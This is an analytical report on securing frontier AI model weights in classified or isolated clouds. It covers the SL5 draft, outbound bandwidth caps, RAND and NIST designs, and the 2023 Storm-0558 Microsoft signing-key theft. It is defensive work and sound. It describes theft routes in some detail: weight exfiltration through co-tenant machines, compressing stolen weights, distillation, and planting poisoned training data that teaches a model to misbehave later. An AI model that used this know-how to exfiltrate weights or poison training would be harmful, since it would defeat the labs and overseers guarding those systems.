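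Researchers who work inside the region also need clearances. The government generally gives these only to US citizens, so a lab that recruits internationally would probably have to divide its research staff. Agencies can clear some people without a contract. According to *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, a 2010 executive order lets agencies sponsor private-sector staff who are critical to the country's infrastructure, normally up to Secret. This might help a lab's security team receive classified warnings about hackers, but it would not give the lab space in a classified cloud.

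Once a company no longer needs access to classified information, the government can end its clearance, and the company must return any classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A lab would presumably still own its ordinary weights. But a model trained on classified data might reveal some of that data, so the lab might have to leave the model behind or destroy it.

### Serving the government from inside a region

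An agency is most likely to sponsor a lab because it wants to use the lab's models. An early example is GPT-4, which Microsoft made available in Azure Government Top Secret in May 2024, more than a year after the public began using it. The work took about 18 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024). The government received its own copy, with no physical connection to the public internet, but defense officials still had to approve the tool before anyone could use it on classified systems.

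Users could not train this copy on new data, a limit Nextgov/FCW attributed to the air gap. With enough GPUs, though, users could train a model on data already inside an air-gapped region, so Microsoft more likely chose to offer only a finished model. The deployment is therefore a good precedent for running a model in an isolated region, but it offers little support for developing one there.

The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS on its classified networks, and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Defense Department's new name), covers networks at IL6 and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official level above the published scale.

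It is much less clear which models are running there. Some of the companies already had contracts in May, while others were still settling the details. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials had not specified which models would run first, when they would arrive or what the contracts were worth. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was also unclear how the department would use them. The list also includes cloud providers and a chip maker, some of which may mainly supply machines for other companies' models.

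OpenAI says that under a separate agreement from earlier in 2026, it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software around them and keeps cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". A lab can therefore involve its own staff inside a classified environment, although a cloud provider still runs the machines that hold the weights. The choice of provider also limits which agencies a lab can reach. When OpenAI signed, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

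Google names Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash as the models it offers at IL6. It supplies the models and the cloud software, and the customer may supply the operators.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Anthropic is missing from the May agreements because of a contract dispute with the department. According to WinBuzzer, the software company Palantir had offered Anthropic's Claude models on the department's platforms but withdrew them. A lab that stored its most important weights in a government region could lose its place there for reasons unrelated to security.

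### The copies outside the region

When a lab serves an agency from an isolated region, the isolation mostly protects the agency, by keeping officials' questions and documents on a classified network. The lab gains little because it trained the model somewhere else and usually sells it to the public from ordinary data centres. A spy who wanted GPT-4 in 2024 did not need to attack a Top Secret region, since OpenAI and Microsoft were running much the same model in their commercial data centres.

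A popular model may have copies in many places. *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic sells Claude through its own platform and through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. Anthropic's platform is available in AWS regions on several continents, including Tokyo, Sydney, London and Paris, according to TechInformed. A listed region may not hold the model's weights, because a provider can pass requests to another region. But each region that does hold them is a possible target, as is the cluster where Anthropic trained the model.

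The risk of a model being stolen depends mostly on the copy that is easiest to steal. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model from a lab's commercial systems and a 0.1% chance of stealing it from an isolated region. If the two chances are independent, the service has a 1 − (0.9 × 0.999) = 10.09% chance of getting the model each year. Making the isolated region completely secure would lower this only to 10%, while removing the commercial copies would lower it to 0.1%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, adding an isolated copy doesn't lower the total risk unless the lab also removes the copies that are easier to steal.

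A lab can't do that with a model it sells widely, and the government regions would not have room for all its customers. AWS plans to add 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon alone provides for up to 5 gigawatts to train and run Claude.

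Isolation can protect a model much more if the lab keeps it for its own research and the model stays inside the isolated region from the start. During training, the lab saves copies of the unfinished weights, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the final model. Researchers also make altered versions for experiments, and backup systems copy everything. If the lab trained the model on a connected cluster and moved it afterwards, it would have to find and destroy all of these copies, and a thief who had already taken one would still have it. The lab would also lose much of the benefit of isolation if it later sold a product built on the same weights.

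### Renting space as a contractor

Defense contractors used to have to build their own computer systems for most classified work. Since 30 June 2026, some have been able to rent space in an AWS classified region instead, through a service called AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. It is so far available only in the Secret-East region. Amazon says a contractor can set up a classified environment there in days, rather than the months it usually takes to buy hardware and prepare a building, and pays only for what it uses.

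This is close to what a lab would want. According to MeriTalk, the workloads belong to the contractor rather than an agency, and each contractor gets its own tenancy, a separate part of the cloud, in the same regions the Pentagon uses. Northrop Grumman, a weapons and aerospace company, was the first contractor to join. AWS is also offering up to $20 million in credits to new customers, including independent software vendors, so it evidently expects customers other than weapons makers.

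However, a lab could not just open an account. The service is for members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for companies that handle classified information. A lab would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Find a sponsor and obtain a facility clearance.
2. Secure an approved site from which its staff can connect.
3. Win a classified contract that authorises it to use a commercial cloud.
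4. Get DCSA's approval for the system it wants to run.
5. Set up a private network link from its site to the region.

The cloud authorisation in the third step is easy to overlook. A letter from DCSA (2024) explains how the agency checks that the government office behind a contract has authorised cloud services for the work. According to ExecutiveGov, a contractor that later decides to use the cloud should first seek the contracting officer's approval. A clearance and one classified contract do not entitle a company to move the rest of its business into the region.

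#### Could a lab run its own research there?

A frontier AI lab probably cannot use these regions for research that has no connection to classified work. Amazon says the service is for "contractor-owned classified workloads", so a contractor can own the work, but the work is still classified. A Defense Department configuration rule published by STIG Viewer (2024) likewise reserves IL6 for storing and processing classified information.

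Not every file in the region has to be classified. GPT-4 was a commercial product when Microsoft put it in a Top Secret cloud, and the operating systems there are presumably commercial software too. They are allowed in because classified work needs them. A lab could probably bring in its weights on the same basis if, for example, an agency hired it to test a model on classified data. The contract would cover that copy and that work, but the lab would have a hard time arguing that it also covered training its next commercial model.

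The Top Secret regions seem to work in a similar way. AWS lists private industry among the "mission partners" that its Top Secret cloud serves. Companies also don't have to own a secure building, because Westway rents out connections to that cloud from government-authorised facilities and networks, including access to Bedrock and high-performance computing. Westway's customers still work under classified contracts with government sponsors. A lab would find it much easier to rent a secure room than to find an agency willing to sponsor its private research.

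### Private sites that a provider runs

A lab can avoid the sponsorship rules by having a provider equip a site for its exclusive use. It then has to check what the provider means by "private". No other customers use a private site's machines unless the lab has chosen them, but the site may still have a network link to the provider, which an air-gapped site does not.

#### AWS AI Factories

AWS AI Factories are private sites where the customer provides the data centre and power, and AWS installs and operates the AI chips, network, storage and cloud services. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) compares the result to a private AWS region. Anthropic's Claude models became available at these sites on 2 December 2026, allowing customers to run Claude in their own data centres for the first time.

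The site does not appear to be air-gapped. According to *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), it connects after launch to the AWS services that the customer already uses, and neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running it entirely offline. The customer and AWS agree on the nationality and clearance of the operating staff, so a government customer could insist on cleared citizens.

AWS says it designs its hardware and firmware so that nobody, including its own staff, can access sensitive workloads. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) extends this claim to Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Cornelißen found no independent test of the claim.

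These promises mainly protect the customer's prompts and documents from AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic's own worry is its model weights, which are now going into buildings that belong to other companies. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those interested. Amazon says only that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, without listing them. Cornelißen found no suggestion that customers could own the weights or take them away. The availability of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model line, varies by country. The variation may reflect concern about theft, but export rules or a shortage of chips could also explain it.

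Each AI Factory running Claude gives Anthropic another site to protect. A lab would benefit more from being the customer itself. It could provide its own building, rent the equipment from AWS and keep its internal models there. AWS lists training frontier models as one of the product's uses. The lab would have to negotiate over the network link, and it should find out whether AWS can operate and repair the site without one. If AWS can't, the lab would have a private cloud with good physical security that is permanently reachable from outside.

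#### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI labs, is taking its platform into SCIFs, the secure facilities covered by ICD 705, to serve US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under a partnership announced on 30 July 2026, the defence contractor Leidos handles accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and integration with agencies' work.

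This means staff from either company might be able to reach a model's weights, depending on how the companies divide the work. A lab supplying a model should have the contract name the people with administrator rights. It should also ask which other classified networks the computers connect to, because SCIF accreditation covers the room and does not alone prove the machines inside are air-gapped.

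A lab could not use this service for its own research without a government customer, but it might be able to hire the same companies to build a private site. CoreWeave knows how to run large GPU clusters for labs, and Leidos knows what government inspectors look for. The site would be built to the SCIF specifications but would not have an agency's accreditation.

#### Google and Oracle

If a customer runs Google's air-gapped cloud itself, the customer's administrators are most likely to be able to copy the weights. The problem for OpenAI or Anthropic would be relying on a direct competitor for software and updates. Even if Google never had access to the weights, it would learn something about the lab's computing needs from designing the installation.

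Oracle has less of that conflict. If a lab's own staff operated an Oracle isolated region, the lab would almost be running an on-premises air gap, but with Oracle's software instead of its own.

The table compares all these arrangements. Its fourth column lists the people whose access a lab should ask about, since outsiders can't check who has access in practice.

| Arrangement | Government sponsor needed? | Who operates it? | Who might reach the weights? | Isolation |
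|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret | Yes | Microsoft | Microsoft's cleared operators | No internet; connected to classified networks |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | Yes | AWS | AWS's cleared operators and the contractor's administrators | No internet; private links to contractors' secure sites |
| AWS AI Factory | No | AWS | Nobody at AWS, according to AWS; the customer's administrators, if the models are its own | Private, but connected to AWS services |
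| CoreWeave and Leidos | Yes | CoreWeave, with Leidos handling cyber operations | Possibly cleared staff from both companies | In SCIFs; network details not public |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Only for classified government work | The customer or a partner | The operator's administrators | Air-gapped |
| Oracle's isolated region | Only for classified government work | Oracle, a partner or the customer | The operator's administrators | No internet |

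### What a lab could use for its internal models

A lab could sign a contract today with AWS, Google or Oracle for a private site for its most valuable internal models, without a change in the law or a government customer. Google and Oracle already sell isolated versions, while AWS would have to agree to cut its usual connections. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these sites can hold a frontier lab's whole research operation, so the first lab to try would take on a large engineering project as well as a security one.

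The government's classified regions are open to a lab's models when an agency has a use for those models. Under existing rules, an agency could go further by commissioning research that involves classified information and letting the lab keep the resulting model in the region for the length of the contract. This would require a willing agency and a carefully written contract, but probably no new law.

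The lab would most likely need a change of policy to put its own commercial research there. DISA could allow approved labs to use IL6 clouds for unclassified work that foreign states are especially likely to target. Alternatively, an agency could argue that keeping frontier weights away from those states is a legitimate government requirement, and sponsor the lab on that basis. The clearance regulation may be worded broadly enough to allow this, but the separate rule reserving IL6 for classified information would still apply. Congress could settle both points by law.

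Even with such a change, the lab would be using the region on the government's terms. Uncleared researchers could not work there, and the lab's right to stay might end with a contract or a change of administration. The lab would need another isolated site ready to receive the weights, because moving them to an ordinary data centre at short notice would expose them to the attackers it had been trying to avoid.

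## Checking whether the region meets the needs of model weights

A lab that has found a sponsor, or a provider willing to build it a private site, still has to check whether the site suits its models. A lab could run a finished model in a classified region for a limited group of users, as Microsoft has done with GPT-4. Training a frontier model would need far more accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in one place, and everyday research would conflict with the regions' rules on staff and software.

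### How weights differ from documents

Providers designed these regions for documents, databases and ordinary applications. The cloud can keep most of that data encrypted on disk and decrypt a file only when somebody opens it, but a model keeps all its weights in readable form for as long as it runs. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte. Holding it would take at least five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and a lab with many users would run many such groups.

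*CloakLM* (2026) explains that this memory is an attractive target because common AI software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. A thief could read the weights through another customer's virtual machine, an idle accelerator on the same internal network, or a device listening to the connection between chips. Federal customers of a Secret cloud can share servers, so a lab in a shared region would have to take the risk from other customers' virtual machines seriously.

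Ordinary security tools also work less well in a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Most of the standards depend on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, too fast for the usual inspection tools. The analysis also found that the standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of the unfinished weights that a lab saves during training.

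The standards it examined include NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security measures, on which IL6 is based. IL6 is still of some use for AI. The foundation considers many of the existing measures essential and recommends adding AI-specific ones, and the SL5 draft takes the same approach.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The attacker may bribe staff, tamper with hardware, break into buildings or record the faint radio signals that computers give off.

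The draft's air-gapped network can span several sites if encrypted links connect them. One site could be an office in San Francisco, provided it meets the same physical standard as the data centre. The network contains "weight enclaves", which are smaller networks for the machines that read the weights directly. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped as well, but each has a narrow, controlled link to the rest of the lab's network, because without one nobody could install code or ask the model a question.

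The enclaves have much stricter rules than the network around them:

- Each enclave stays within one facility, and the lab may not connect enclaves at different facilities over a network.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted drives.
- Machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. This includes the small programs that run on the accelerators themselves.
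- Nobody can write and run code interactively inside.
- Operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need two people's approval. At least one must be a weight custodian, a role with the lab's highest level of vetting.

Two authorised people also have to be present whenever anyone is in the secure areas. Visitors, including suppliers' engineers, need a fully vetted escort throughout. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

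Much research can happen outside the enclaves. For example, a model inside could design an experiment and send the plan to the wider network. A confined machine there could run the new code without a full human review because the machine would have no direct access to the weights.

A lab can't buy everything the draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block access from their host server, even if an attacker controls it. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a provider can't promise a fully compliant site just by offering its newest hardware.

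The draft will change. MATS, a research training programme, lists work on the next version as a project its participants can join. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 standard and on "AI705", a set of additions to ICD 705 for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). A lab signing a contract now should leave room for new requirements, especially in the building, which is the hardest part to alter later.

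### What IL6 and ICD 705 already cover

Thiergart and colleagues say the complete standard will build on IL6, and they take their building requirements from ICD 705. A lab that meets both would therefore not be starting from scratch. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned draft of the fuller list, describes IL6 as several sets of rules stacked together:

- FedRAMP High, the strictest general baseline for federal cloud services.
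- CNSSI 1253, which adapts the NIST catalogue for national security systems.
- Additional rules for classified information.
- The Defense Department's own additions, known as FedRAMP+.

The SL5 catalogue starts from this stack, changes some of the choices and adds new measures.

The table compares the published requirements for classified clouds and secure facilities with the March draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the draft leaves the rest for later.

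| Area | IL6 or ICD 705 | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Links to SIPRNet and other approved circuits | No links beyond the lab's own secure sites |
| Separation inside | Software can separate federal agencies | Physically separate weight enclaves |
| Data leaving | Approval and monitoring of transfers to less sensitive clouds | A hardware cap on the speed of each enclave's exit |
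| Software | Reviewed releases of a large commercial cloud | Minimal software and only signed code in enclaves |
| Links between sites | Strong government-specified encryption | Two suppliers' encryptors, and protected cabling for enclave traffic |
| Staff | Cleared US citizens | Two vetted people present, and two approvals for work on weights |
| Building | Secure walls, alarms, soundproofing and protection against emissions | Shielded racks for machines that run protected models |
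| Accelerators | General protection against counterfeit parts and malicious code | Chips that shut out the server, encrypt their traffic and resist tampering |

A government region is stronger than the draft requires in some respects. Its staff hold government clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against this attacker. Government contractors can also use encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum. An outside official inspects a government SCIF, whereas the draft lets the lab's own security chief certify the building. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

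The region's main weakness for protecting weights is that a classified cloud offers dozens of services, when a weight enclave should have almost none. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, Thiergart argued that every addition gives attackers more to exploit, so SL5 depends on making systems radically simpler. A lab could leave most cloud services switched off, but the control plane and identity system would still be running.

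A lab would also have to turn off automatic copying between Availability Zones. Such copying is sensible for intelligence reports, but under the SL5 draft a lab could not send its weights from one data centre to another over the region's fast internal network. It would have to keep each enclave in one facility and carry any backup to another building on an encrypted drive.

### Capping what leaves the enclave

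The outbound cap is the part of the draft best suited to weights. Guards and monitoring software rely on recognising stolen data, and may fail if a thief disguises it. A cap limits the total data that can leave, so it works even if the lab never recognises the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes by any method.

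The trillion-parameter model contains 8 trillion bits, since a byte is eight bits. Over a link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so someone could do it during a quiet night shift. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, so the lab has much longer to notice.

But a thief might not need every bit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that an attacker could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter. Compression would damage the model, but in their scenario the attacker can retrain it after the theft. A state that wanted a frontier model would presumably have the computers to retrain it. The lab should therefore plan for the shorter times below.

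| Outbound cap | Copying time at one byte per parameter | Copying time at one bit per parameter | Plain text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 21 million words a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 21,000 words a second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 116 days | 2,100 words a second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 3.2 years | 210 words a second |

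The last column assumes six bytes per English word and no compression. People read about four words a second, so a 1-megabit link could supply roughly 5,000 people reading continuously, which is plenty for a lab's own researchers. A 100-kilobit link could still supply about 500 people, and a thief would need almost four months to copy even the compressed model over it.

AI agents write much faster than people read, so a lab that used them heavily might reach the limit. The lab could compress the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending only a plan, which weaker models outside would carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the strongest models answer narrow questions in very few bits while a weaker model outside writes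 the full text.

Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number for the cap, because it depends on the model's size and how long the lab wants to delay a thief. They also assume that the model is much larger than the outputs the lab needs. A small model that produced long videos would break that assumption, and the lab would need some other protection.

Even a well-chosen cap leaves two risks. The weights could leave by a route the cap doesn't cover, such as a second cable, a fault report or a drive in somebody's bag. Someone could also collect a large number of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called a distillation attack. A cap of 1 megabit per second would protect the weights, but the link could still carry nearly 11 gigabytes a day. That is well over a billion words, more than enough for distillation, so the lab would still have to control who could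 question the model and how much they could ask.

#### Whether a cloud customer can impose the cap

In a shared region, a lab probably could not impose this cap by itself. Its administrators could limit their own outbound traffic with a network rule, but software would enforce the rule. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall may be able to change its rules. Someone who controls the provider's control plane might be able to change them without exploiting a flaw. A hardware limit, such as a connection that physically cannot carry more than 1 megabit per second, holds even if an attacker takes over every computer behind it.

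As with a diode, a limiter at the lab's own offices would control only the lab's link. Data could still leave through the provider's support systems or another customer's connection, so the provider would have to install a limiter inside the region. It could hardly limit the whole region's traffic without slowing down every other customer, so it would have to give the lab its own machines, storage and internal network, with the limiter at their only exit.

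At that point the lab would have something close to a private site inside the region. A provider might build one for a large enough customer, but a standard account does not include it. A lab considering a service like AWS Secret Cloud for Industry should ask whether the service's separate tenancy includes separate cables or only separate software settings.

The cap is much easier to arrange at a site built for one lab. The contract could allow only one outbound connection, with a limiter that the lab owns and inspects. It could also require the provider's logs and fault reports to go through that connection. The provider might resist, because its engineers would get less information about faults and would have to visit the site more often. AWS AI Factories would need a bigger change, since they connect to AWS's other services after launch.

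### What RAND and NIST propose

The SL5 draft covers a lab's whole research operation, while RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers only a building for inference, which means running a trained model. RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component does only what its design allows. These proofs are practical only for simple components, so RAND leaves out every feature the building does not need.

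A diode that only lets data in protects the weights from theft over the network, but it also blocks the model's answers. The design presumably uses separate one-way paths for questions and answers, and the answer path would still need a limit on how much data it can carry. The diodes would mainly stop an attacker from using the answer path to send commands back in.

RAND accepts that the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. In 2024, RAND thought no lab could yet reach SL5, but it now says engineers can build an SL5 inference facility with proven technology. It also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so a lab is unlikely to find a provider with a finished product.

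*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, is broader and less demanding. It analyses threats, makes basic recommendations, and divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It suggests that some high-security centres limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways in both directions, but it does not choose a limit or require hardware to enforce it. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

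The two publications differ in how useful they are to a lab that uses a facility someone else runs. RAND's summary of its design does not specify who should operate the building. The design's fixed software and few features would leave an outside operator less to change, but the operator's staff would still be close to the machines. A lab would have to write its own rules for those staff.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between a model's users, the company that owns it and the outside company that runs the data centre. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either. Their main technical answer is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so the operator cannot read it. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current versions were not built to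 withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

The NIST draft also identifies the baseboard management controller, which a lab could easily overlook. This small separate computer in each server lets administrators restart the machine, change its startup settings and install firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so the lab's own software may not detect misuse. In a provider-run region, the provider normally controls these devices. The lab should ask for a separate management network for its servers and require two people, one of them its own employee, to approve firmware changes.

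A lab could not rely on either publication to treat an existing classified region as approved for weights. NIST's guidelines don't automatically apply to national security systems, and this draft leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. RAND's design is for a purpose-built facility. The SL5 draft comes closest to setting rules for an outside operator, because it requires a fully vetted escort for any supplier's employee who lacks the highest level of vetting. If a provider's technicians ran the enclaves, the lab would have to vet them as thoroughly as its own weight custodians or escort them on every visit.

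### Research

Research is the hardest work to move into a government region. Researchers change code many times a day, try new software and often want to inspect a model as it runs. The SL5 draft allows much of this on the wider air-gapped network, but not in the enclaves. Some research has to happen inside the enclaves, including interpretability research, which needs the weights because it studies a model's internal calculations. Researchers doing this work would have to write their code outside, wait for it to be tested and signed, and then send it in. They couldn't adjust it while it ran.

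Nobody seems to know how much this would slow a lab down. MATS lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as a project still to do. A lab could run its own trial cheaply by cutting one research team off from the internet for a month and comparing its output with that of a similar team. The lab would also learn which websites, code libraries and approvals cause the longest delays before it paid for a building.

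Staffing is an even bigger obstacle because of the citizenship rule for Secret clouds. In *Security*, Thiergart said that a very high proportion of frontier labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that the labs cannot replace some of them. She also thought the government's clearance process was too slow for the industry and that dividing information as strictly as classified programmes do would reduce productivity too much. A private site could admit foreign researchers under the lab's own vetting rules, but the SL5 draft lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens as an open question.

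Thiergart doubted that labs could persuade their best engineers to move to remote data centres. Under her later draft, the engineers could work from a secure office in a city, much as customers of classified regions already do, so the data centre's location matters less.

The lab would also want to protect its ideas, which are often small enough to pass through any practical cap on outbound data. RAND says that protecting them from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would affect every researcher who knew something important, including those who never used the weights. A lab could reasonably begin by isolating the weights and a small group of researchers, and accept that some of its ideas would remain easier to steal.

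### Training

Training needs the most computing power in one place. AWS plans to add AI capacity to its government regions, but government customers will use much of it. The SL5 draft limits each enclave to one facility, so a lab could not combine spare accelerators from several buildings for one training run.

Labs increasingly want to train a single model across several data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre to do this. The sites have to exchange updates to the model constantly, and each full update can be about as large as the weights. Under a 1-megabit cap, sending one uncompressed update for the trillion-parameter model would take 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs might instead carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that training across sites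 may be impossible under their rules.

Importing data is easier than exporting it, because a lab can bring in a very large dataset through an inbound diode or on drives without loosening the outbound cap. The SL5 draft requires the lab to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it before use, because an attacker could plant examples that teach the model to misbehave later. Screening will miss some of these examples whether the lab uses its own air gap or a provider's region, since detecting them reliably is still an unsolved research problem.

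The lab would also have to plan for constant repairs. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can stop a run that has lasted for weeks. Checkpoints let the lab resume the run, but each one has to stay inside the enclave with the same protection as the finished model. If outside technicians replaced the broken parts, the lab would need enough vetted escorts for every shift. A permanent team of vetted technicians supplied by the provider would therefore be quite valuable.

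Code changes are easier to manage in a long training run than in research, because a lab can test and sign most of the code before the run begins. Engineers will still need urgent fixes when something goes wrong, and without interactive access they would have to diagnose faults from logs and send in a signed repair. The lab should rehearse this on a smaller run, because waiting a few days for a fix would leave a very expensive cluster idle.

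Training therefore fits a private site if one facility has enough power and accelerators for the whole run, but it is a poor use of a shared government region. An agency could sponsor a job there that needs less computing power and has a clear government purpose, such as fine-tuning a finished model on classified data.

### Inference

Inference fits these regions best. The software can stay the same for weeks or months, a small vetted team can run it, and text answers are small enough to fit within a tight cap on outbound data. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart was unsure whether labs could continue inference at SL5 at all. RAND's August 2026 design suggests that they can if they accept fewer users and features.

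A public chatbot would not work in the region, because hundreds of millions of people could not share a 1-megabit link and an attacker could pose as any one of them. Products that fetch live information from outside would also need a path for requests to leave the region. An agency's analysts, by contrast, are a known group whose questions and documents can stay inside it. The lab could limit how many words each analyst receives a day and investigate anyone who repeatedly reached the limit.

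Using a model to automate a lab's own research lies between these cases. The lab controls all the users, but many of them may be AI agents, which produce far more text and run far more experiments than people do. The work would also need many accelerators, probably more than a shared government region could supply. A private site with a weight enclave could handle the work if the lab ran most of the agents' experiments on nearby machines outside the enclave and kept the outputs short.

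Isolating inference alone would leave the copies of the weights on the training cluster exposed. To isolate the training of a frontier model as well, a lab would almost certainly need a purpose-built site. A government region could still help the lab serve agencies and learn how to run a model without the internet.

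## Examining the provider: the theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023

A lab in an isolated region usually has to trust the provider with the key that signs login tokens. In 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials who worked on relations with China. Microsoft has still not established how the group got the key.

The most detailed public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of federal officials and private security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its main competitors. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Much of the technical detail came from Microsoft, which cooperated fully but lacked some of the records it needed.

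### The intrusion of 2021

Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000, and Microsoft assesses that it is based in China and spies for the state. It has long attacked login systems. Google linked it to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The Aurora hackers wanted to know where companies kept their login source code and keys, and which engineers had written the code. Investigators also connect the group to the 2011 theft of secrets behind SecurID, a system that generated login codes for tens of millions of people. A lab should expect an attacker like this to target the identity system early.

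In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile network company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already hacked a device belonging to one of Affirmed's engineers. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account and connected the device to its network without noticing that it had been hacked. The hackers copied one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to pose as the engineer. Between April and August 2021 they opened internal documents, and Microsoft concluded that they were looking for information about identity systems and the management of its Azure cloud.

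Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, mainly because it is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that the company knows of. That is fairly weak evidence, and the Board noted that Microsoft had nothing specific to support the connection. Either way, the intrusion is a warning to labs that they can't vet the companies a provider buys after they sign a contract with it.

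### How a consumer key opened government mail

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers, such as people with a personal Outlook.com account, and another, now called Entra ID, for companies and public bodies. Each has its own signing keys, and a key from one should not work in the other.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer system. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed this after running into difficulties while strengthening the system. Engineers changed consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft had automated the job for business customers and intended to do the same for consumers. After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to the manual process, it stopped changing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts to the responsible teams about the age of keys, so the stolen key still worked in 2023.

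A consumer key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it came to open the others:

1. In September 2018 Microsoft began to publish one shared list of public keys for both identity systems. Customers had asked for applications that worked with both kinds of account.
2. Microsoft's documentation told developers to check which system a key belonged to. Its software libraries checked that a token's signature was mathematically correct, but left this second check to the developers.
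3. In 2022 the teams responsible for Microsoft's mail systems switched to the shared list. They assumed that the libraries did both checks, and did not add the missing one.
4. Business and government mailboxes then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

The mail service checked that a token's signature was genuine but not whether the key that signed it was valid for government accounts. These dates also mean that if the hackers stole the key in 2021, they could not yet use it to open government mail this way. The key became far more useful a year later because of a change unrelated to the theft. A provider that loses a key with limited access therefore shouldn't assume that the access will stay limited.

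Microsoft does not know when the hackers discovered the flaw. It told the Board that they might have found it by trial and error and had worked out ways around its defences in test accounts. An attacker could likewise prepare to attack an isolated region by rehearsing in the provider's commercial cloud.

### What the hackers took

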